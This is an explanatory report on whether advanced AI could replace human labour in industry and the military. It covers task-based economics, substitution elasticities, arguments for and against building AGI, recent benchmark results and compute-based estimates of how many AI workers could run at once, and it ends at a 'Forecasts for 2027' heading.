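# Can advanced AI substitute for human labour at scale in industry and military operations?

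## What does it mean for AI to substitute for human labour?

Labour is one of the basic inputs to production, alongside capital (machines, buildings, computers) and natural resources, and armies depend on it as much as factories do. A firm with money can order more machines, and the makers of machines can build more plants to meet the orders, but the supply of people cannot be expanded in this way. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, has features of both labour and capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), an economic model of automation, treats it as a separate input called "artificial labour", which performs tasks that would otherwise need workers but which firms can reproduce, accumulate and own as they do capital.

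Substitution means that AI or a machine does a task in place of a person, to a standard the buyer or commander accepts. Most public argument is about jobs rather than tasks.

### Tasks, jobs and complements

A job is a set of tasks done by one person, and a task is a single piece of work. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) credits the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane, writing in 2003, with the idea that technology takes over particular tasks rather than whole jobs. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation, according to Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. An AI system that does one of these tasks well changes the job without replacing the worker.

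Even these tasks can be divided further. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break the O\*NET entry for teaching economics into planning a lecture, recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions, grading, reading the students' faces and more. They assume that all human work splits into small, unchanging "atomistic" tasks of this kind. People often respond to worries about automation by saying that technology also creates new tasks for people, but in Korinek and Suh's view, new occupations only recombine old atomistic tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, consists of describing a desired output, typing, reading the result and judging it. If so, a machine that can already do these tasks could do the new job as soon as it appears. The argument seems weakest on how tasks are combined, because a lecturer also has to keep track of the plan throughout,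 and a system can do each task well and still fail to do that.

A complement is an input that makes another input more valuable instead of replacing it. In a car factory, a camera system that passes or rejects each weld without human review substitutes for a weld inspector's inspections. A screen that circles suspicious welds for her to examine is a complement, because each hour of her time then covers more welds. Her job may also include halting the line, arguing with the welding crew and tracing a bad batch of wire, which neither system does.

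A ground robot, which is an uncrewed vehicle steered remotely, can substitute for a soldier in carrying ammunition to a forward position, but people still have to load, steer and repair it. The same robot complements the mortar crew at that position, because each member can do more when more shells arrive.

AI that complements workers can still reduce the number employed. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced. The workers did the same tasks faster. But if demand for the service stays the same, about 13 percent fewer workers can supply it. Whether employment falls therefore depends on demand, which cannot be determined by testing the software.

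### How easily one input stands in for another

Economists measure how readily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio between two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by one percent. If robots become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms raise the ratio of robots to workers by about 2 percent when σ is 2, and by about half a percent when σ is one half. At very high values of σ, the inputs are interchangeable and buyers choose the cheaper one. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output. For example, if two inputs count equally, σ is one half, and a firm starts with the same amount of each, then increasing one input tenfold while the other stays fixed raises output by about 82 percent. No increase in that input alone can more than double output.

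"Substitute" can refer to substitution between capital and labour within a task or to substitution between tasks, and each has its own elasticity. In Korinek and Suh's model, once machines can do a task, a unit of capital and a unit of labour are perfect substitutes in that task. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, since good bookkeeping cannot make up for missing deliveries. An AI could therefore replace bookkeepers completely and still leave an economy short of drivers.

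*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that models which treat labour and automation as a whole as perfect substitutes need an elasticity of substitution (σ) far above existing estimates. This is a good reason not to assume that substitution is already easy. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could do most human tasks, because the estimates come from machines that could do only some. The same paper notes that in task-based models the elasticity for the economy depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, so σ can rise as that share rises. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, AI becomes a perfect substitute for labour only once automation is complete. Much of the disagreement over σ therefore comes from different expectations about how much AI will be able to do.

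### Ability, cost and supply

To substitute for human labour at scale, AI has to pass three separate tests: ability, cost and supply. It must be able to do the task to the accepted standard. It must do so at a lower full cost than a person, including the cost of adapting the system to the workplace, running it, paying people to check it and making good its mistakes. Finally, someone must be able to build and run enough of it to cover the work in question.

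The standard economic account focuses on cost. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes firms that compare the unit costs of labour and capital for each task and assign the task to whichever is cheaper. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds output quality, regulation, consumer preferences and how routine the task is. These factors mostly concern the standard the buyer accepts, which is part of the ability test.

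A system can pass one test and fail another, as a hypothetical example shows. A factory pays two weld inspectors a total of 120,000 dollars a year, and they spend half their time looking at welds, so that task costs 60,000 dollars. A supplier offers a camera system that is as accurate as the inspectors, so it passes the ability test. Adapting it to the plant costs 400,000 dollars, or 80,000 a year over five years, and upkeep adds 20,000 a year. The system fails the cost test because it costs 100,000 dollars a year to do 60,000 dollars' worth of work. If forty similar plants shared the cost of adapting it, each would pay 2,000 dollars a year plus 20,000 for upkeep, and the system would easily pass. But if the supplier could equip only ten plants this year, the system would fail the supply test, and the other thirty would go on employing people to look at welds. A different camera might cost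 almost nothing and be available everywhere, yet fail the ability test because it misses one cracked weld in fifty when the buyer tolerates one in ten thousand.

Closing that last gap is often the expensive part. Li and colleagues, who work mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and IBM, studied how much it costs to make computer vision, software that interprets images, accurate enough to do people's work. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts, partly to learn how accurate a system would have to be. They estimated the cost of each further gain in accuracy from experiments in which they adapted vision models to particular tasks. Adding data, computing power or model size brings diminishing returns, so going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. They then converted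 accuracy into working time saved, assuming that a person has to resolve whatever uncertainty the system leaves.

They found that when firms act alone, automation is worthwhile for about 11 percent of these visual tasks, measured by pay. Most of the saving came from automating part of the work and leaving the rest to people. The percentage rises sharply when many firms share one system, as with the forty plants.

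The 11 percent is an estimate from a model calibrated to one kind of AI, not a count of firms that had switched. Li and colleagues expect a considerably larger share once language models are included. General-purpose models also bring the economics closer to the case where firms share costs, since one developer pays for training and thousands of firms use the result. The shape of the cost curve is more robust than the 11 percent estimate, and it suggests asking how much the last few percent of reliability would cost whenever a demonstration looks impressive.

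The cost test is easier to meet in war, because a commander may be willing to pay many times a soldier's wage for a machine that keeps the soldier off an exposed road. The harder tests for military substitution are whether machines can do the job under fire and whether there are enough of them at the front.

### Why human labour is a limit

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, projects unemployment of about 4.9 percent for 2026, or some 186 million people, according to UN News (Lennon, 2026). Those figures imply a world labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom roughly 3.6 billion have work. *Strengthening the Foundations*, a statement by the ILO's director-general (Houngbo, 2026), implies about the same number of workers, since it puts informal employment at 2.1 billion people, nearly 58 percent of the global workforce. This total is a headcount.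 Under ILO rules, it includes anyone who did at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the survey week, as Our World in Data's *Work and Employment* explains.

The world's working-age population is growing slowly. Leibbrandt and Lam's *The Global Labor Market and the End of World Population Growth* uses United Nations projections in which the population aged 15 to 64 rises from 5.3 billion in 2025 to a peak of 6.3 billion in 2070. That is less than 0.4 percent a year, and almost all of the increase is in Africa. The Population Reference Bureau's *The Future of Work in 9 Charts* counts only people aged 25 to 64 and puts the peak at just over 5 billion by 2072, followed by a long decline. Working-age populations stop growing sooner in richer countries. According to the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2025*, demographers had long expected the population aged 20 to 64 across the OECD, a group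 of mostly wealthy states, to stop growing in the middle of this decade.

The supply of human labour could grow somewhat. Houngbo puts the "jobs gap", a measure of unmet demand for work that is broader than unemployment, at 408 million people. Finding work for all of them would raise world employment by about a ninth. Later retirement or easier childcare would add more workers. Each of these gains is limited, however, and the share of adults in the labour force is falling, to a projected 60.5 percent by 2027.

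More money does little to speed up the supply of people. A child born in October 2026 will not turn 15, the age at which statistics can first count them as a worker, until 2041, and will not reach the OECD's lower limit of 20 until 2046. Occupations that need long study add more years. Apart from migration, the number of people who could work or serve in a country in the late 2030s is therefore already close to settled. Someone with a forty-hour week works less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. Each person also has to learn every skill from the beginning, so a factory that has trained one hundred welders must still train the next one in full, and it loses a welder's skill when she retires.

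### Labour that investment can add to

An AI that could do the same work would escape most of these limits, and economists have begun to model this. In *GATE*, the human workforce grows at a fixed rate set outside the model, while investment in computing adds "digital workers", so labour gradually becomes something an economy can accumulate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) let investment add to the stock of workers just as it adds to machinery, and a key quantity is the cost of building an AI that can flexibly replace a person. These models work out what would follow from such an AI, but they are not evidence that anyone can build it.

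An AI model is a large file of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on data. Running the trained model is called inference, which the glossary to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the process in which an AI "generates outputs based on a given input". A copy is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run from the same stored file. A developer therefore pays once to train a skill that every copy then has, whereas each of the hundred welders must be trained separately.

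Copying an AI model's file costs almost nothing, but running each copy requires computing capacity, or compute. Engineers measure compute in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations, or in the equivalent number of H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia AI processor. They measure a language model's work in tokens, the units of text it reads or writes, each about three quarters of an English word. A human-equivalent AI worker is the amount of running AI needed to do one person's daily work on tasks the AI can do. That may take one copy or several, so the number of copies can differ from the number of workers.

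A model that only answers single questions can do little of the work employers pay for. An AI agent works through many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a robot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more strictly, as systems that plan toward goals, adapt when outcomes are uncertain and act "with little to no human oversight". The limit on oversight matters for the cost test because an employer who needs a person to watch the system all day must still pay that person's wage.

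### Thinking work, physical work and work reserved for people

To do cognitive work at a computer, an AI needs only compute and access to the right files and programs. Physical work also requires a body with motors, sensors and a power source, so factories must build a machine for each place where the work happens. How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Korinek and Suh note that a basic computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while walking over uneven ground, which most people do without thinking, takes a great deal of computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds the paradox into a growth model by assuming that some essential physical tasks hold back the rest. Evidence from robots is needed to establish whether such tasks exist and for how long.

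In other work, a person is part of what the buyer or the public wants. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society keeps for people even though machines could do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. A state may also require an officer to authorise an attack. Better software does not pass the ability test in these cases, because the accepted standard includes a human being. These rules can change, though, and competition puts pressure on them. A country can keep human judges even if its neighbours replace theirs, but an army may find it harder to keep a slow human approval step that its enemy has dropped.

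A single job can combine different kinds of work. A weld inspector judges images, walks the line and may sign a certificate that the law requires a qualified person to sign. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that broadly matches human abilities, differ on whether it must do the physical work too. Korinek and Suh define AGI as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform, which includes walking the line. From here on, this report uses AGI in the narrower and more common sense of AI that can do virtually all the thinking work that people do. Such an AGI could judge every weld in the factory, but it would need a robot to reach the welds and a change in the law to sign the certificates.

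## Is building a machine with human-level intelligence beyond human ability?

If no one can build an AGI, AI will take over only the tasks that narrower systems can do, and the supply of people will continue to limit the rest. Sceptics have argued since before electronic computers existed that no one can build one, but they disagree about why. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts their arguments by the obstacle each one proposes. Some sceptics hold that no computer program could produce human-level language. Others think that such a program could exist but would take impossibly long to run, or that no one could find it by training on a feasible amount of data. Still others believe that today's designs lack the capacity, or that thinking is not computation at all. The arguments about all machines matter most here, because engineers who meet an obstacle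 to one design can try another.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, a program contains only what its programmers put there, so it cannot do thinking that they could not have done themselves.

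Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave several answers. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. A sceptic could reply that dice surprise people too. He also asked how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. His best answer, near the end of the paper, was a proposal to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. The engineers would know how to order the machine to learn, but not how to order it directly to do what it learned to do. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, fits this description. It started with only the rules of chess, trained by playing against itself, and within a day was beating the strongest chess program of the time, which none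 of its developers could have done.

### A brain too simple to understand itself

According to a popular saying, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. George Pugh included a version in a 1977 book and credited it to his father, Emerson Pugh, who used it around 1938. As an argument that people cannot build a machine with human-level intelligence, the saying depends on two premises: that a mind cannot understand anything as complex as itself, and that people cannot build what they do not understand.

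The first premise assumes that one person must hold all the necessary understanding. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but thousands of engineers can build one because each understands a part and writes down what they know. The second premise is false because people can make things without understanding how they work. Farmers bred sweeter maize for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and parents need no neuroscience to produce a child. A recipe can also be far simpler than the thing it makes. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, while a list of the brain's connections would have a hundred trillion or more entries. Much of the difference comes from growth and learning. People might therefore come to understand a recipe for intelligence without understanding the intelligence it produces.

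### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could apply them. He showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic has a true arithmetical statement that it cannot prove. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. On his account, if a mathematician's mind were a machine, her reasoning would amount to some formal system, F, and there would be a true statement, G, that F could not prove. But she can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true. She can therefore do something that F cannot, so her mind is not F. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and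 suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no ordinary computer can imitate.

The problem is the step where she sees that G is true. Gödel's argument shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F, a complete account of her own reasoning, contains no contradiction. Nobody has such an account, and people often contradict themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960, before Lucas's paper came out. Turing had already observed that no one had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits Gödel found in machines.

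Penrose suggests that brains may exploit some exotic physical process. If they do, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sees no reason why engineers could not build machines that exploit it too. The disputed ability to certify the consistency of one's own mind is also unusual, and no employer pays for it.

### Systems that no one can model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith make a broader claim, which they have developed over several years. They started in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) by arguing that AGI is impossible because it would have to converse, programs can only implement mathematical models, and no mathematical model can capture human dialogue. Chatbots have since made the premise about dialogue much harder to defend.

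The later version covers all "complex systems", a term it uses for living things and most of nature. Such systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, change with context and never settle into a stable set of possible states. Computers run algorithms, which implement models. On this view, no amount of computing power will reproduce the behaviour of a system that no one can adequately model.

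The argument relies mathematically on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as taking a great many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a game multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal odds. The average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 percent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 0.9, so over many rounds a single gambler loses about 5 percent a round and ends up with almost nothing. Someone who knew only the crowd's average would badly misjudge her prospects.

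Machine learning depends on a related assumption, that later cases will come from the same distribution, or mix of situations, as the past cases used for training. A model trained to make few errors on past cases is mathematically guaranteed to make few errors on later ones only if this assumption is true. People and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample contained, so the guarantee no longer holds.

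A physicalist might answer that the brain is a physical system and that computers can simulate physical systems. In the 1980s, the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger principle that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith are also materialists, but they reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, these would have to cover roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their environment, and no one can measure all of that.

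This is a good reply to a plan to simulate a brain particle by particle, but it is a much weaker argument against AI in general. A system can succeed without a guarantee of success, and people also learn from a limited past and then face a changed world. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain is physical and responds adequately to such changes without preparation. On their view, then, some physical system can do this, and evolution produced it without any model of a brain. They would need to show that engineers cannot produce another. Their argument does support a concern about reliability, because a trained system may do well for years and then fail in a new kind of situation, and only tests on new situations can reveal how often this happens.

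### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise argument that building such a machine is beyond human ability. The paper accepts that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist, but claims that no one can find it by learning from data in any realistic time. It calls the search intractable, meaning that the work required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, at size 100, a task whose work grows as the cube of its size takes a million steps, while one whose work doubles with each unit of size takes about 10^30.

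They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution, D. Each sample pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. Strings of zeros and ones encode both, and n is the length of the longest situation. She has to find a program, A, no longer than some limit K, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set that people might show in situation s, the program has to satisfy

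Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

and her method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ can be very small, provided that they do not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose that there are two possible behaviours, that one of them is right, and that n is 100. If the power is 2, the program has to be right in 50.01 percent of situations, and the method has to find it only once in ten thousand tries.

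Van Rooij and her co-authors make their imagined engineer's other conditions just as generous. Her data contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists, and that program may run quickly. Real engineers have messier data and higher standards, so if her problem is hopeless, theirs should be too.

The proof links Dr. Ingenia's problem to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program labels them all correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver is promised that one of these is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could give it the puzzle's examples, treating each label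 as a "behaviour", and test the resulting program on fresh examples. They would repeat this many times and keep the best program. If it beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it did not, there is none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues therefore expect any AI built in the next few decades to be a "decoy", impressive in casual use but wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the claim to capacities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because any efficient way to make the pieces and join them would also be an efficient way to make the whole.

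### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof because the meaning of D changes. Van Rooij and her co-authors describe D as a source of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Perfect-vs-Chance may therefore involve examples that have nothing to do with people, and a method could fail on those while learning human behaviour well. The proof then establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

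He shows the gap by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every step still goes through, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet more than a decade ago. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable. Similarly, mathematicians can show that timetabling in general is very hard, but a school secretary may still finish this term's timetable in an afternoon.

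Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows distributions that no one has observed in human behaviour, such as the output of cryptographic functions designed to look random. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, as when chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that its distribution is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suits images, and an unknown design might suit human behaviour equally well.

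One could also try to show that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable. People can do long calculations with pen and paper, and perhaps some of the results are too random-looking to learn from. But learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps, and deliberately removing those steps would make the problem artificial.

This objection seems to refute the proof as published. It does not show that AGI is feasible, and Guerzhoy does not claim it does. He agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that no one has proved AGI inevitable.

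Several less formal arguments also depend on what a system can learn from data. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and predicted that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums. Guerzhoy notes that this may mean that bigger models had not reached their limit, or that a model can learn something like a model of the world from text alone. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general. The problem is roughly to work out which of one's beliefs an event leaves unchanged. But people do not solve it perfectly either, so a machine that did their work would not have to.

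### Machines that build more complex machines

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that a machine can build another machine more complex than itself, contrary to the old intuition that a maker must be more complex than what it makes. The case that human-level AI is possible begins with this result. Von Neumann described a machine with three parts. One part builds any machine from a written description, another copies descriptions, and the third runs the other two in turn and attaches the copied description to the new machine. Given a description of all three parts, the machine builds a working copy of itself, complete with its own description. If someone adds a further device to the description, the machine builds a copy of itself plus that device, which is more complex than the original.

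Biologists later found that cells treat DNA in the same two ways that von Neumann's machine treats its description, reading it as instructions and copying it without interpreting it. His design refutes the supposed law that a machine cannot build something more complex than itself, but it does not specify what description would produce intelligence.

### Evolution as a precedent

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Chalmers argues that people, who have foresight, should therefore be able to produce it too, and probably much faster. Hardly anyone who accepts evolution can deny that a physical process can produce a human mind, so the dispute is about how hard it is to build a machine with the same intelligence.

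The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weak evidence of how likely it was to evolve. Even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how it arises will live on a planet where it did. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this observer-selection effect and looked for evidence that it does not distort. For example, octopuses and crows solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of them could, so considerable intelligence evolved more than once. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own lineage, but not in theirs. However, the common ancestors probably already had nerve cells, so these cases don't show how hard that earlier step was, and neither animal took the last step to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the observer-selection objection loses some or all of its force,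 depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

They also considered repeating evolution inside a computer. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a summary of the debate, they estimated that matching all of evolution's computation would take more than another century of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Copying evolution's method in full is therefore not practical.

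Guerzhoy cites evolution as evidence against claims of intractability. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, yet physical processes on Earth produced them, then either an enormously unlikely event took place or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. He finds the second easier to believe. The observer-selection effect weakens this argument, as he partly acknowledges, because any observers would find that such an event had happened, however unlikely it was. Intractability also concerns how quickly the work grows with the size of a problem, so one success at one size does not strictly contradict it.

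### Training as a search

Engineers can search faster than evolution did, so they do not have to repeat it. Turing compared changes to his child machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change to correct it.

A language model starts as billions of random numbers, which modern training adjusts automatically. The computer gives the model some text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, calculates how much each number contributed to the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times with more text. Each trial in evolution provides much less information, mainly whether an animal lived to breed. Engineers choose the design, the data and the measure of error, but they do not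 write the rules the model ends up following and mostly cannot read them. Training therefore shows that people can build something that does the work of a mind without first understanding the mind.

The search may not find human-level ability, and only results can show how far training goes. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that this proves only that suitable numbers exist, not that training will find them. They add that the theorem assumes a fixed function, while the demands of the real world change.

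### Copying a brain

A second route is brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its workings on a computer. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. This route does not depend on a theory of intelligence or on a lucky search, but it needs very detailed measurement and is a long way behind. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) maps a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how strongly cells affect one another and how they change with experience.

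The measuring problem that Landgrebe and Smith describe applies most strongly to emulation. An emulation would need to capture every particle only if thought depends on details that fine, and no one knows how much detail is enough. As of 2026, emulation is a reason to think human-level AI is possible in principle, but only trained models have a prospect of supplying labour soon.

### What trained systems could do by 2026

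Developers usually answer sceptics with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that the scores mean much. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Models from several developers could also recite some of the published solutions, presumably because the solutions were in their training data. When SWE-bench Pro, a later set built to avoid this, was released, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, while comparable models scored more than 70 percent on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap arises because the newer tasks are longer and harder. Memorised answers raise a model's score, but the flaws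 can also lower it when tests reject correct solutions.

Scores on two harder benchmarks rose sharply within about a year. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version with 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between strong models. However, these problems have definite answers, unlike much intellectual work.

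ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. A system enters small game-like worlds without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works. The standard score is the fair one for comparing models, but an employer would buy the model and its software together, so the higher score also gives some indication of what a finished product might do.

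Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible, but they predict that machines will fail to cope with anything new when tested on material kept out of their training. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against that prediction, at least for small, closed worlds that stay the same from one attempt to the next. An office is a harder case because its customers and rules change from month to month.

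Whether Astra amounts to AGI is in dispute. OpenAI says it saturates ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that it is an AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied that it was in the days after its release (Expansión, 2026, *AGI has arrived*). Van Rooij and colleagues would not accept any such claim, because they hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Taken literally, that rule means no result could count against them. If AGI means AI that can do virtually all thinking work, high scores on puzzles and mathematics are not enough to show it. Whole paid projects, such as those in the Remote Labor Index, are a more direct test. Guerzhoy expects that if a human-level system arrives, people will see it working before anyone can prove that it is human-level.

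### Matching the work without reproducing the mind

Many arguments against AGI concern reproducing a human mind, whereas an employer buys work. Turing made a similar distinction in 1950 when he set aside whether machines can think and asked instead whether one could pass for a person in written conversation. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected that a system could behave just like a person and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers replies that such a system would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. A firm that needs its accounts done, for example, would get the same accounts either way. The objection matters where the buyer wants a conscious person, as in some kinds of care, and for how people ought to treat such machines.

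The intractability theorem also sets a standard that most work does not require. Dr. Ingenia's program has to behave as a person might in every kind of situation. A bookkeeping system never has to comfort a colleague or write a novel, and it can work in ways no person would as long as the books are correct. It can even make strange errors if they are rare enough and cheap enough to correct.

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares the best a machine can do to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather but is enough for a farmer deciding when to cut hay. Their 2026 paper goes further and calls language models very effective in software engineering, provided that people carefully review the output. As long as an expert must check every page of an AI's work, the AI complements the expert. It becomes a substitute only when its errors are rare enough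 that the buyer stops paying someone to look for them.

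## How many AI workers could run at once?

Since each running copy needs compute, the stock of chips limits how many AI workers there can be. Estimates of that number all start from the same division:

number of AI workers = compute available ÷ compute needed to do one person's work

Analysts can estimate the available compute fairly well because companies' financial reports give a good idea of chip sales. The compute needed per AI worker is much harder to estimate. It depends on how many operations a model performs per token and how many tokens it uses to do a person's daily work. Human work isn't measured in tokens, and published guesses at the daily equivalent differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

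### From training a model to running it

A developer that has just trained a model has enough chips to run very many copies of it. To process one token, a language model performs roughly two operations for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer also calculates the adjustments, and a training run processes trillions of tokens in a few months. When the run ends, the same chips can process customers' tokens.

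Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run it on 300,000 tasks at once. He started from an outside estimate that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which over four months is about 3 × 10^18 FLOP a second. He estimated that each token takes 10^12 FLOP, so the chips could process 3 million tokens a second, or ten tokens a second for each task. OpenAI would not need memory for 300,000 copies of the model, since one copy can work on many tasks at once.

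A model that generates ten tokens a second matches the pace of a human expert if each token is worth a tenth of a second of the expert's thought. GPT-4's tokens were worth much less than that, so the 300,000 figure is a number of tasks rather than expert workers. It is probably somewhat high even for tasks, because chips generating text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

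Davidson then assumed that each new GPT would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before. Training would take a hundred times as much compute, but generating each token only ten times as much, so the number of tasks the training chips could run would rise tenfold with each generation. That gives 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. In *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* he extended the series to 3 billion for a hypothetical GPT-8.

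The assumption about size has not held up. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, less than Davidson's figure for GPT-4 and far below the 10 trillion that his rule implied. Developers found ways to improve models without increasing the computation per token. They also began training models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which increased the number of tokens needed for a task.

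### Forecasts for 2027

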